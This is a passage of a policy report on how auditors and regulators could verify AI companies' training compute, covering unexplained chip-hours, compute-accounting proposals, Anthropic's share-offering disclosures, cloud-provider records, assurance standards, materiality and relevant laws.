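| Employees' own use of the models | 500,000 | 6.9% |
| Idle, including spares and repairs | 500,000 | 6.9% |
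| Unexplained | 360,000 | 5.0% |

The unexplained hours are what 500 chips supply in a month. At 40% of the H100's 16-bit peak, they could hold a training run of

360,000 hours × 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP per hour = 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP

That is five times the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 and a twentieth of its upper threshold of 10^25. For a strict upper limit, the auditor would use the peak speed, which gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in a 16-bit format and twice that in an 8-bit format.

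The same 5% is worth much more at a larger company:

| H100s | Unexplained GPU-hours per month | Largest hidden run per month, at 40% of peak | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 360,000 | 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 19 to 20 months |
| 100,000 | 3.6 million | 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 2 months |
| 1,000,000 | 36 million | 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 6 days |

If an audit leaves 5% of the computing on a million H100s unaccounted for, that remainder could amount to 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP in six weeks, the length of Anthropic's delay. This is nearly twice what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. A fixed percentage lets larger companies hide larger runs, so a regulator that wants to rule out a run of a given size should limit the remainder in chip-hours.

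The distribution of the unexplained hours also matters. A company could easily train a model on 500 connected chips that were missing from the logs all month, but gaps of a few minutes between jobs, spread over all 10,000 chips, are nearly useless for training because a large run needs many chips at the same moment and takes time to load. An auditor should also check whether the remainder is positive every month. Clock errors and rounding would sometimes make the logged jobs add up to more than the hours available, so a remainder that is always positive needs another explanation.

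The auditor needs separate evidence of idle time. If the company calculates idle time by subtracting the logged jobs from the hours available, the remainder is always zero and the balance can't reveal unlogged jobs. Chip counters or power readings could show whether the chips were really idle. Without them, the auditor has to add the idle hours to the remainder. In the invented month, this raises the remainder to 860,000 hours, or 12% of the total, enough for 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

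The auditor also can't use the balance to detect hours that the company logs under the wrong job. If serving customers took only 1.2 million of the 1.54 million hours listed for it in the table, the other 340,000 hours would have gone to something else, and the remainder would still be 5%. The auditor would have to test the logged jobs, for instance by re-executing a sample.

Chips missing from the inventory cause a different problem, because their hours appear on neither side of the balance. Lifland therefore has auditors check both that the computing they can see is divided as the company claims and that the company has no other computing that they can't see. A small remainder in the balance is evidence only for the claimed division.

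### Dean and Larsen's proposal

Dean and Larsen's November 2026 proposal describes how a company could keep such accounts. They want companies to move chips to other work, such as serving customers and safety research, to slow the research that makes models more capable. Others could rely on a company's promise to do this only if they had a way to check how it divides its computing. Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest something similar in their guest post, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. If slowing down becomes necessary, they would give companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research, though they aren't certain that the benefits would outweigh the harms.

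The first step is a database of all the computing the company uses. Each job has an entry that lists its GPU-hours, chip type, time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the entry also points to the program and the datasets. An example entry shows a training job of 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200s, with the employee's username and the name of the training program. For inference, the entry gives the model and the number of tokens.

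Dean and Larsen would also link jobs to each other. A coding agent can start its own experiments, so the agent's entry would list the research jobs it launched, and each of those jobs' entries would point back to the agent. An auditor could then trace a chain of jobs instead of judging each one separately. The entries would include transcripts of what the model read and wrote, except where the company has promised not to keep a customer's data. For those customers, the auditor would see the number of tokens but couldn't read the text to find out what kind of work it was.

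In the second step, the company converts the hours on different chips to one unit, separates capabilities work from all other jobs, and estimates idle time. Idle time covers downtime, spare chips kept ready to replace broken ones, and new racks that haven't started work. Including new racks is sensible because the inventory can then begin on the day the chips arrive rather than on a date the company chooses.

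The company would then publish the result, perhaps every two weeks, and a third-party auditor would verify it. Besides the shares, the report would give the chip-conversion ratios and describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company had classified as unrelated to capabilities. At first, the company could publish the report as part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. Dean and Larsen want it moved as soon as possible to a document that carries real legal liability, such as the company's financial disclosures. They accept that executives could still deceive the auditor and that staff could mislead the executives, but they expect liability to make the chief executive and the board check the figures much more carefully.

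They don't consider these basic steps robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under competitive pressure would have strong reasons to misreport. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. Nobody has tried the system at an AI company, so the 6% comes from reasoning about what could go wrong and how much each safeguard would help. The error in practice could be much larger, or smaller.

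Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the limit the auditor has to check. In one of Dean and Larsen's scenarios, companies may use at most 15% of their computing for capabilities research. If the 6% means percentage points of all computing, a company that reports 15% could be using 21%, or 40% more than the limit. The same error would hardly matter for checking the larger drop they use as an illustration, from 66% to 20%.

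### Putting different chips in one unit

Dean and Larsen suggest "H100-equivalents" as the common unit, but a chip's conversion rate depends on the work it is doing. By 16-bit peak speed, the older A100 counts as 0.32 of an H100. But when a model generates text, the chip often spends most of its time fetching parameters from memory, and by memory speed the A100 counts as about 0.61 of an H100.

Suppose a company serves customers on 5,000 A100s and does research on 5,000 H100s, all of them busy around the clock:

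| How the company converts A100s | Research as a share of all computing |
|---|---|
| No conversion, one chip-hour each | 50% |
| By memory speed | 62% |
| By 16-bit peak speed | 76% |

The logs are the same in all three cases, yet the highest share is 26 percentage points above the lowest, which is more than four times the error that Dean and Larsen hope to achieve.

A company could also convert between chip types using their rental prices. According to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch*, the start-up Silicon Data publishes an index of hourly GPU prices based on about 100 sources, and the exchange operator CME plans to offer futures on Silicon Data's indexes for the H100 and the newer B200. The biggest open question in this market, according to Newcomer, is whether computing is standardised and interchangeable enough to trade. A price-based ratio would also keep changing, because chips lose value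 quickly when new ones appear. If the price of A100s fell by half, the example company's research share would rise even though its machines were doing the same work as before.

Which ratio a company uses probably matters less to an auditor than whether the company sets it in advance and keeps it. The company should also report the unconverted hours for each type of chip, so that others can redo the calculation. Peak speed is the right basis for a limit in FLOP because it gives an upper bound.

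### Errors of quantity and disputes over category

When a company reports that it spent 20% of its computing on capabilities research and the auditor finds 25%, one of them may have the hours wrong. The inventory may omit a chip, a job may have run longer than its entry shows, or the conversion ratio may be wrong. Further evidence can, in principle, resolve errors like these.

The two may also agree on the number of hours but disagree about how to classify the work. Suppose a company spends 50,000 GPU-hours training a model to notice its own mistakes. The researchers call this safety work because the model gives fewer dangerous answers. The auditor points out that the model also writes better code. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, this is capabilities research, because they include any work that has a positive effect on capabilities, whatever else it does. But almost anything that improves a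 model has some such effect. Dean and Larsen consider the exact definition less important than ensuring that a company can't gain much capability from work it has put in another category.

The proposal's own example contains a small dispute of this kind, over how to count the 2% of computing that serves customers and also feeds into training. On the proposal's website, the shares add up to 100% only if the 2% is separate from the 19% for serving customers. Dean and Larsen's blog post describes the same chart but includes the 2% in the 19%, so the total is 98%. A difference of two percentage points matters little here, but a company could have far more work that both serves customers and supplies training data.

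The random sample of 30 projects is meant to expose wrong labels. Larger projects are more likely to be drawn, so the chance of catching a mislabelled one depends on how much computing it used. If mislabelled projects make up 10% of the computing in the non-capabilities category, the sample has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one. If they make up 2%, the chance is about 45%. Someone still has to recognise that the project is mislabelled from a description the company writes.

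An auditor could report measurement error separately from disagreement about what counts as capabilities research. For example, the auditor might conclude that capabilities research took 61% of the computing, give or take 2 points for errors in the hours, and that another 4% is in dispute. A reader who defines capabilities research broadly can then add the 4%. A single margin of 6 points would hide the fact that better records could reduce only the part that comes from errors in the hours.

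Cankaya's more basic objection is that verifying only aggregates, such as a model's total training FLOP or the split between training and inference, probably wouldn't be enough for an agreement that restrains AI development in the United States and China. Two companies could each report using 20% of their computing for research but run very different experiments. The job logs that Dean and Larsen propose would partly meet this objection, because an auditor could examine individual entries as well as the total.

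### What Anthropic's share offering shows

Companies that sell shares to the public already have to publish accounts, and are legally liable for false statements in them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, was the first from a standalone developer of frontier models. According to its cover, the prospectus is preliminary and may change. Anthropic amended the filing twice in the next fifteen days, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

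The filing's full-year accounts are audited, but Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that the results for the first nine months of 2026 are unaudited. The table covers only those nine months. Its half-year figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which added its own estimates, and its third-quarter figure comes from the market-data company Sacra.

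| 2026 | Amount | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure, January to June | $8.95 billion | Anthropic, unaudited |
| Compute and infrastructure, July to September | $9.86 billion | Anthropic, unaudited |
| Serving paying customers, January to June | $2.38 billion | Anthropic, unaudited |
| Free access to Claude, January to June | At most $0.64 billion | Estimate by Tom's Hardware |
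| Training, research and internal use, January to June | At least $5.93 billion | Estimate by Tom's Hardware |

Tom's Hardware calculated the last figure by subtracting the two above it from the half-year total. It makes up 66% of that total, while serving paying customers makes up at most 27%, down from 44% a year earlier. The 66% is a share of spending, not chip-hours, and includes safety research and employees' use of Claude, so it doesn't measure the same thing as the 66% capabilities share in Dean and Larsen's invented example.

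The split between customers and research also depends on an accounting rule that outsiders can't see. Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it assigns the cost. For example, a company may need spare chips to serve customers at busy hours and use them for experiments at night. It could reasonably count their cost under either customers or research, and the choice would change the shares.

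The filing allows a rare comparison between an outside estimate and a figure the company published later. The first version left the total of Anthropic's compute commitments blank, so Tom's Hardware added up the deals named there and got $782 billion to $807 billion. A week later, Anthropic put its commitments at $895.4 billion, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. The estimate was 10% to 13% lower, which is close given that the filing mentioned other deals without describing them and the two totals may not cover exactly the same payments.

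Even the correct total reveals little about how much computing Anthropic uses now. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the total had grown to $900.9 billion by 10 November, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 and much of the rest spread over the years to 2045. Strauss and O'Reilly criticise the filing for not disclosing how much of the contracted capacity Anthropic has received or used. The filing also doesn't report how many tokens Anthropic's models processed. Strauss and O'Reilly contrast this with oil and gas producers, which the same regulator requires to report how much they produce and what it costs.

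### Why dollars don't convert into FLOP

Anthropic's compute costs rose by 77% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, to $9.86 billion, but its computing probably grew by much less. About $5 billion of that went on short-term capacity, which the company described as significantly more expensive than capacity under its long contracts. If short-term capacity cost twice as much per chip-hour, and Anthropic had bought none in the second quarter, the $5 billion would have bought as many chip-hours as $2.5 billion spent under the long contracts, and total chip-hours would have grown by about 32%.

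The timing of the expense is also a problem. Anthropic records the cost of cloud computing when the capacity becomes available, even if the company doesn't use it, and Tom's Hardware reports that its contracts with Google and Amazon include minimum payments regardless of use. Anthropic is also moving from buying cloud services to leasing equipment directly, including $161 billion in five-year leases of Google-designed TPU chips from Broadcom. Accounting rules treat leased equipment more like an investment and spread its cost over time. The expense recorded in a given quarter for the same chips doing the same work could therefore differ depending only on the contract.

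An auditor who converted the money into FLOP anyway would need a price and a utilisation rate. At an assumed $2 per H100-hour and 40% of peak speed, $5.93 billion buys 4.2 × 10^27 FLOP. At $4 and 20%, it buys 1.1 × 10^27. The uncertainty is larger than this factor of four because Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD and doesn't disclose how much it has of each. The total would also include experiments and internal use, as well as training.

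Financial accounts also could not reveal a single hidden run. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40% of peak, which would cost $14 million at the same assumed price of $2 per H100-hour. That is 0.14% of Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter. An accountant looking for errors that would matter to investors would have no reason to pursue a discrepancy that small.

A compute auditor may find the contracts more useful than the totals. The filing names Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Nscale, Lambda, Broadcom and AMD as suppliers of computing or chips. To check whether the inventory is complete, an auditor could ask each supplier what it delivered, then search the payment records for suppliers the filing doesn't name.

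### What cloud companies can confirm

A cloud company usually knows which chips each customer had, for how long, where they were, and whether they belonged to one tightly connected cluster, which large training runs need. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, one advantage of verification through compute is that only a few companies have the necessary computing power, so an auditor wouldn't have to approach many.

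These records give an upper bound on training compute. If a developer trained in a 16-bit format on 1,000 H100s rented for 90 days, it used at most 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The true amount could be much lower, because the chips may have spent most of the time serving customers or standing idle.

The auditor should calculate this upper bound from the chips the cloud company allocated, not from the amount it charged. Discounts, free credits or computing supplied in return for shares can make the bill too small to give a valid upper bound. Minimum payments can also make the bill larger than actual use would justify, but that only loosens the bound.

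Each cloud company can also confirm only its own share of a developer's computing. If a developer rents from four of them and each reports 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the developer's combined bound is 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the EU threshold. For a company with as many suppliers as Anthropic, the combined bound will be so far above any threshold for a single model that it can't be used to tell whether a particular run crossed one. It is still useful for the inventory because it limits how many chip-hours the developer has to explain.

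To add up a developer's rentals, the auditor has to know which customers belong to it. A US export rule of 16 November 2026 deals with the same problem. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, suppliers need a licence to provide chips to a data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to computing power equivalent to more than about 760 H100s. The rule counts customers by their ultimate parent company and includes intermediaries that knowingly serve them. The authorities treat a data centre as a possible violator if its operator doesn't answer questions about its customers. 760 H100s running at 40% of peak for a year would perform 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. The rule doesn't currently apply to data centres inside the United States, and ChinaTalk doubts that the government will enforce it.

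Cloud records show much less about how a customer divided its chips between training and other work. The cloud company might see that 5,000 chips drew power in a pattern typical of training, or that their traffic stayed inside the cluster, but it normally can't see which model the chips were working on, because the job logs that could show this belong to the developer.

Leasing could weaken the evidence further. A cloud company that operates the machines has its own record of when they ran, but a firm that only leases out equipment may know how many chips it delivered and not how they were used. If Anthropic or a contractor it pays operates the chips leased from Broadcom, an auditor could still confirm the number of chips with an outside source, but would have to get the hours of use from Anthropic or its contractor.

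Even separate companies may have an interest in each other's figures. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic. Together with Microsoft, they also sell it computing, resell its models and compete with it. An investor might prefer not to discover that Anthropic had broken a limit, while a competitor might be glad to report it. The cloud companies' billing records are still probably reliable, because both sides check them when money changes hands and a false entry would distort the cloud company's own accounts.

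That protection does not exist when the developer owns the cloud. Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designed, in data centres it runs. There is no outside customer to dispute the bill if the research division's hours are wrong, and the same management controls the inventory, the scheduler log and the internal charges. Only the firms that manufacture the chips and the utilities that supply the power hold independent records. An auditor could use these to find a data centre missing from the inventory, but not to check how Google divided the hours on the machines it declared.

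## What standard of proof an audit finding can meet

An auditor of training compute will usually end up with an estimate, the developer's own records and perhaps some records from a cloud company. Accountants are used to such evidence and regularly sign reports on estimated figures, such as a bank's future loan losses. Many now do the same for greenhouse-gas emissions. A haulage company, for example, estimates its emissions by multiplying the litres of diesel it burned by a standard factor of about 2.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide per litre. The hardware-based estimate of training compute has the same form, multiplying chip-hours by FLOP per chip-hour.

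### Limited and reasonable assurance

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board writes standards that accountants in many countries follow. Its standard for sustainability reports, *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (Malaysian Institute of Accountants, 2025), covers emissions figures for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. It doesn't apply to training compute. Krywko reported in September 2026, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that nobody had yet set a standard for what a rigorous AI audit involves.

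ISSA 5000 defines two assurance levels. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states a positive opinion, such as "in our opinion, the developer calculated its declared figure correctly in all material respects". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and states only that nothing came up to suggest a material misstatement. An audit of a company's accounts gives reasonable assurance, according to IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

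Neither limited nor reasonable assurance corresponds to a percentage. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025) describes limited assurance as a range, from just above the point where the auditor's work raises readers' confidence by a clearly more than inconsequential amount to just below reasonable assurance. Two limited-assurance reports on the same compute figure could therefore rest on very different amounts of work, and a reader would have to compare the auditors' lists of procedures to see the difference.

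The guide also explains that reasonable assurance is never absolute, because auditors test samples and much of their evidence is "persuasive rather than conclusive". An auditor can therefore give a positive opinion without measuring training compute directly, if the evidence is persuasive enough for the particular statement the auditor signs.

The two levels differ most when the auditor finds an anomaly. For reasonable assurance, ISSA 5000 requires the auditor to obtain evidence for management's explanation. For limited assurance, the auditor must ask management about the anomaly and then consider whether the answer calls for more work. In an example from the guide, a food company attributes a fall in its emissions to lower production during a lockdown. People probably bought more of the company's tinned and dry food at that time, so a member of the audit team suggests checking the sales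 records before talking to management again. The records show that sales rose, which casts doubt on the explanation.

Suppose a developer's utilisation is half that of its competitors, and the developer blames hardware failures. A limited-assurance auditor might accept this explanation if nothing contradicted it, but a reasonable-assurance auditor would have to look for the failures in the repair records. If the limited-assurance auditor began to think the figure might be materially wrong, they would also have to keep investigating until they had established whether it was.

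### Testing an estimate

An older version of *ISA 540*, the IAASB's standard for estimates in financial accounts, defines an estimate as an approximation of a monetary amount "in the absence of a precise means of measurement". Training compute fits this definition well, except that it is not a monetary amount. The current version, *ISA 540 (Revised), Auditing Accounting Estimates and Related Disclosures*, took effect for financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2019. *ISA 540 Flowchart Three Testing Approaches* shows that auditors can retrace how management made the estimate, make their own, or use evidence from later events. ISSA 5000 requires at least one of these approaches for reasonable assurance.

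To retrace an architecture-based estimate, the auditor would check that 6ND suits the model, that N is the number of active parameters, and that D matches the token log. The standard rightly requires the auditor to test the method, the assumptions and the data separately, since a developer can apply the right formula to a false token count.

An auditor who makes a separate estimate may give a range instead of a single number, but must have sufficient evidence for every amount in the range. The auditor therefore can't simply assume the typical utilisation of 20% to 60%. Without evidence that this developer's chips could have run at 60%, the auditor would first have to narrow the range, for instance with a test run on the developer's cluster.

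Later events are especially useful because EU developers must estimate their compute before the main training run begins. If the run ends before the auditor signs the report, the auditor can replace the estimate with the actual number of training steps and chip-hours.

For limited assurance, the auditor checks only that the company used an appropriate method, applied it consistently and had good reason for any changes to it. The auditor then considers whether further checks are needed. The auditor must also reconcile the figure with the underlying records, but this wouldn't expose a false figure if the developer had also falsified the token log. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, cautions that experience of applying ISSA 5000 to estimates is still limited.

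Financial auditors often write directly to a company's bank to confirm its balance, so that the company can't alter the reply. In a compute audit, the equivalent is to ask the cloud company how many chips the developer had and for how long. ISSA 5000 requires auditors to consider such confirmations, though not to obtain them, and only for reasonable assurance. The IAASB also warns that information from outside a company may be less reliable if the auditor can't access the evidence behind it. A cloud company's one-line statement of chip-hours would be weaker evidence than its allocation log.

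### When an error is material

A misstatement in a compute figure is material if it is large enough to change a decision based on that figure. ISSA 5000 sets no percentage threshold, so the auditor has to weigh each error's size, nature and circumstances.

For a legal threshold, how large a misstatement must be to be material depends on how far the developer's declared figure is below the limit. A developer that declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP against a limit of 10^25 is 2 × 10^24 below it, so an understatement of 25% of the declared figure would be material. One that declares 10^24 could have used nine times as much without crossing the limit. An overstatement by either developer wouldn't affect its duties. A fixed percentage threshold for materiality would therefore be too strict for most developers and possibly too lax for a few.

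Small errors also add up. Suppose the developer that declared 8 × 10^24 left out 0.4 × 10^24 for attention, 0.9 × 10^24 for rejected synthetic data and 0.8 × 10^24 for a late training stage. None alone would bring the total to the limit, but together they raise it to 1.01 × 10^25. Auditors must judge errors individually and together, and ask management to correct them. If management refuses, the auditors must find out why and take the reason into account in their conclusion.

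The nature of an error can matter more than its size. If an employee deleted the log of a 10^23 FLOP run, the missing amount would hardly change the total, but the auditor would have to consider fraud and ask whether other logs were missing.

An auditor who can't get enough evidence may be able to give a qualified conclusion, which makes an exception for the part in doubt. If a qualified conclusion isn't sufficient, the auditor must decline to give a conclusion or withdraw. The same applies if management refuses to state in writing that it has provided all the relevant information. *Frontier AI Auditing* would also have auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason. This rule would be useful for compute, because without it a developer over the limit might prefer an audit with no conclusion to one that finds it over the limit.

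### Four levels for AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of a company's safety and security. It mentions logs, allocation records, compute accounting and hardware checks. The table adds other kinds of evidence about compute at the levels where they seem to fit.

| Level and duration | Evidence about compute | What a finding could state | When the paper expected the level to be ready |
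|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, weeks to a few months | Written statements about training | The declared figure follows from the stated inputs | Already possible |
| AAL-2, months | Samples of training logs, allocation records, chip counters, cloud records | The declared run agrees with the sampled records | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, several years | Full logs with hashes, re-executed segments, company-wide compute accounting | The company had no undeclared run above a stated size | Possibly early 2027 |
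| AAL-4, continuous | Tamper-evident logs, sealed meters, signed readings, surprise inspections | The same, even if the company is trying to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

The paper describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Its cost estimates, which are very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for an AAL-2 audit, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. According to the paper, auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take claims about compute on trust. They might notice mistakes but are less likely to detect fraud, and even at AAL-2 they couldn't rule out undisclosed training runs.

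The names are a little confusing. The paper calls AAL-1 "limited assurance", but acknowledges that an engagement that brief wouldn't qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. AALs also describe an audit of a whole company, whereas an accountant gives assurance about a particular statement. One report can give reasonable assurance about one statement and limited assurance about another, as long as readers can tell which is which.

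An auditor can give different levels of assurance on different claims about compute. Suppose a cloud company confirms that a developer rented 500,000 H100-hours for a training run. Even at the H100's 8-bit peak, those hours allow only 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the auditor could give a positive opinion that the run stayed below 10^25 FLOP without seeing any training logs. The same auditor might be able to give only limited assurance, or none, that the developer had no other runs.

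AAL-3 is the first level at which an auditor could rule out other runs. The paper's example of a conclusion at that level is that "compute accounting confirms no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold". This would be very demanding for a large company. At 40% of peak, a run of 10^25 FLOP would use about 0.08% of the chip-hours that a million H100s provide in a year, so the accounts would have to explain all but 0.08% of the total. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, they would have to explain all but 0.8%, while Dean and Larsen hope to limit the error in their proposed accounts to about 6%.

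The dates for the top two levels also look too early for audits of training compute. The paper says they depend on significant investment starting soon, and describes AAL-4 as infeasible at the time of writing. AAL-3 would include a form of "proof of training", which could mean ordinary re-execution of hashed segments. Even its designers don't expect the zero-knowledge version to be ready before mid-2029. Signed readings from chips, which would help most with AAL-4, may not be widespread until the 2030s.

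### A declaration of 8 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose a developer declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP against a limit of 10^25. With the European Commission's margin of 30% of the declared figure, the true amount is between 5.6 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25. If the 30% is instead a share of the true amount, the highest possible value is higher:

8 × 10^24 ÷ (1 − 0.3) = 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP

and the lowest is 8 × 10^24 ÷ 1.3, or 6.2 × 10^24. Both ranges include the limit. An auditor should state which definition applies, because a developer that declares 7.5 × 10^24 is safely below the limit under the first but not under the second.

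Even when a range includes the limit, the true amount can be much more likely to fall on one side of it than the other. If honest errors follow a bell curve and 95% of them are within 30% of the declared figure, the chance that the true amount is above 10^25 is about 5%. If only two-thirds of errors are that small, the chance is about 20%. The Commission doesn't specify what share of errors the margin should cover. Both calculations assume that errors are as likely to be high as low, which may be too generous to a developer with a reason to stay below the limit.

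If the auditor has checked only the developer's records, a defensible finding might be:

> The developer's records support its declared figure of 8 × 10^24 FLOP under the European Commission's counting rule. That figure may be off by up to 30%, so the true amount could be from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, and we cannot confirm that it is below 10^25. We relied on the developer for the number of tokens and the training hours, and did not look for undeclared training on other machines.

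This is close to limited assurance, but more informative than the usual wording. The usual wording, that nothing has come to the auditor's attention, would also be true, but many readers would take it to mean that the model was under the limit.

Better evidence could justify a firmer finding. Suppose the cloud company confirms that the developer used 6 million H100-hours. At the 16-bit peak, that would be 2.14 × 10^25 FLOP, so the run stayed below the limit if utilisation was under 47%. The typical range for utilisation doesn't settle this. The auditor therefore loads saved checkpoints from several stages of the run, trains from each for an hour on the same cluster, and counts the tokens. If utilisation is between 36% and 40% every time, the auditor's own estimate is 7.7 × 10^24 to 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The auditor could then write:

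> In our opinion, the developer used less than 10^25 FLOP for the declared training run. We estimate that it used 7.7 × 10^24 to 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The cloud company confirmed the chip-hours, and we tested utilisation at several stages of the run. We express no opinion on computing outside this cluster, including any that the developer used to generate synthetic data.

The second finding still rests on an estimate, and it assumes that the test hours were typical and that the developer used the same number format throughout. But the auditor obtained the two most important inputs without relying on the developer's logs, and the conclusion would be wrong only if utilisation were well above anything seen in the tests. If each test used 3,000 chips for an hour, it would take only 0.05% as many chip-hours as the run.

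When the estimated range includes the limit, the auditor can describe the uncertainty, but the decision rule determines whom it counts against.

| Decision rule | Result for the first finding | Who bears the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The declared figure decides | No extra duties | The public |
| The developer must show that it stayed below the limit | Extra duties | The developer |
| The regulator must show that the developer exceeded the limit | No extra duties | The public |
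| A range that includes the limit leads to a closer audit | No extra duties until the auditor has more evidence | The developer pays for the work, and the public waits for the result |

The Commission's guidelines are closest to the first rule, since developers should notify the Commission when their estimate meets the threshold. This gives developers an incentive to choose the estimation method that produces the lowest figure.

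If the limit is 10^25 FLOP, an error of 30% of the declared figure makes the burden of proof important. If the developer has to prove that it stayed below the limit, every developer that declares more than 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP takes on the extra duties, including those that really are under. If the regulator has to prove that the developer went over, it can't act until the declared figure exceeds 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP, and a developer that declared slightly less could have used almost 1.86 × 10^25 FLOP. German police make a similar allowance for speed cameras, subtracting 3 km/h from readings of up to 100 km/h before they fine a driver. That is acceptable for a camera with an error of a few percent, but an allowance of 30% would let some developers use nearly twice the limit without taking on the extra duties.

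The fourth rule seems the best of these, because a few hours of testing is a small burden compared with the harm of either mistake. It needs a deadline, though, and a default for cases that remain uncertain. If the developer refuses the tests, the regulator could reasonably presume that it is over the limit. If the developer cooperates and the result is still unclear, the regulator could use the best estimate.

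### What the law lets auditors see

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator the most direct access to compute figures. Its Annex XI requires most developers of general-purpose models to document how much compute they used for training, for instance in FLOP, and how long training took. The Commission can request this documentation, and any other information it needs to assess compliance, under Article 91. If the information isn't enough, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to request access to the model through an online interface or other technical means, including its source code. The Commission can fine a developer that supplies incorrect or misleading information up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

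Access to a finished model lets an expert check the number of parameters, but it doesn't reveal how many tokens the developer trained the model on or how many chips the developer used. For those numbers, the Commission would have to request the logs under Article 91. Neither article mentions cloud companies, so outside confirmation of the chip-hours could depend on the developer's consent. The Act also doesn't require developers to hire an auditor to check the figure.

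Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires audits, but not of compute. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that, unlike the California and New York laws it draws on, SB 315 requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

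The Senate version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require them to read these on its premises and take no copies. The auditors report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency. They must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", although there are no agreed standards for auditing AI, and the act doesn't specify an assurance level.

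Compute appears only in the act's definition of a frontier model, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The act doesn't require developers to publish a compute figure or auditors to check one. A developer that crosses 10^26 without admitting it can therefore avoid hiring an auditor who might have discovered this. The auditor of a company already covered by the act could perhaps ask for compute records to check that the company had treated all its frontier models as such, but the act doesn't mention this. Fines for a first violation go up to $1 million. Anthropic spent more than that on computing every 15 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

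California passed two laws on auditors in 2026. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* reports that SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups on standards for auditors, while AB 1405 creates a register and bans unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits. The advocacy group's summary doesn't mention compute figures, but the working groups could include them in the standards. Anyone who audits only compute would need to find out whether that counts as an AI audit under AB 1405. The same article describes a Virginia law that only requires a legislative commission to study how to license auditors.

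The White House accord of 29 September 2026 calls for companies to have internal controls, an internal team to test them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. It is voluntary and carries no penalties, as the National Law Review explains. The accord doesn't specify what qualifications auditors need, how independent they must be, or whether anyone will publish their reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method.

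The passages quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* cover model capabilities, alignment, and threats such as cyberattacks. They don't mention training compute or how companies divide their computing, so an auditor could do everything the passages describe without checking a compute figure. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they could add compute checks later.

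### Can a paid auditor be independent?

Scholl argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that auditors who compete for AI companies' business will give them the quickest and cheapest approval the rules allow. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate packages of loans. If an agency wouldn't give a package the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. Government certification of the agencies didn't prevent this, because the penalties for bad ratings came years later and were always too small to threaten them. Scholl also notes that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of only $745,000.

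The Transparency Coalition draws the opposite lesson from finance, that auditors have a strong reason to protect their reputation. Arthur Andersen collapsed after fraud came to light at the energy company Enron, whose accounts it had signed off on. Scholl accepts that Andersen's clients left, but replies that governments have since deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain.

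To address the objection, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. It also proposes standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a separate body that inspects auditors and can revoke their accreditation. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

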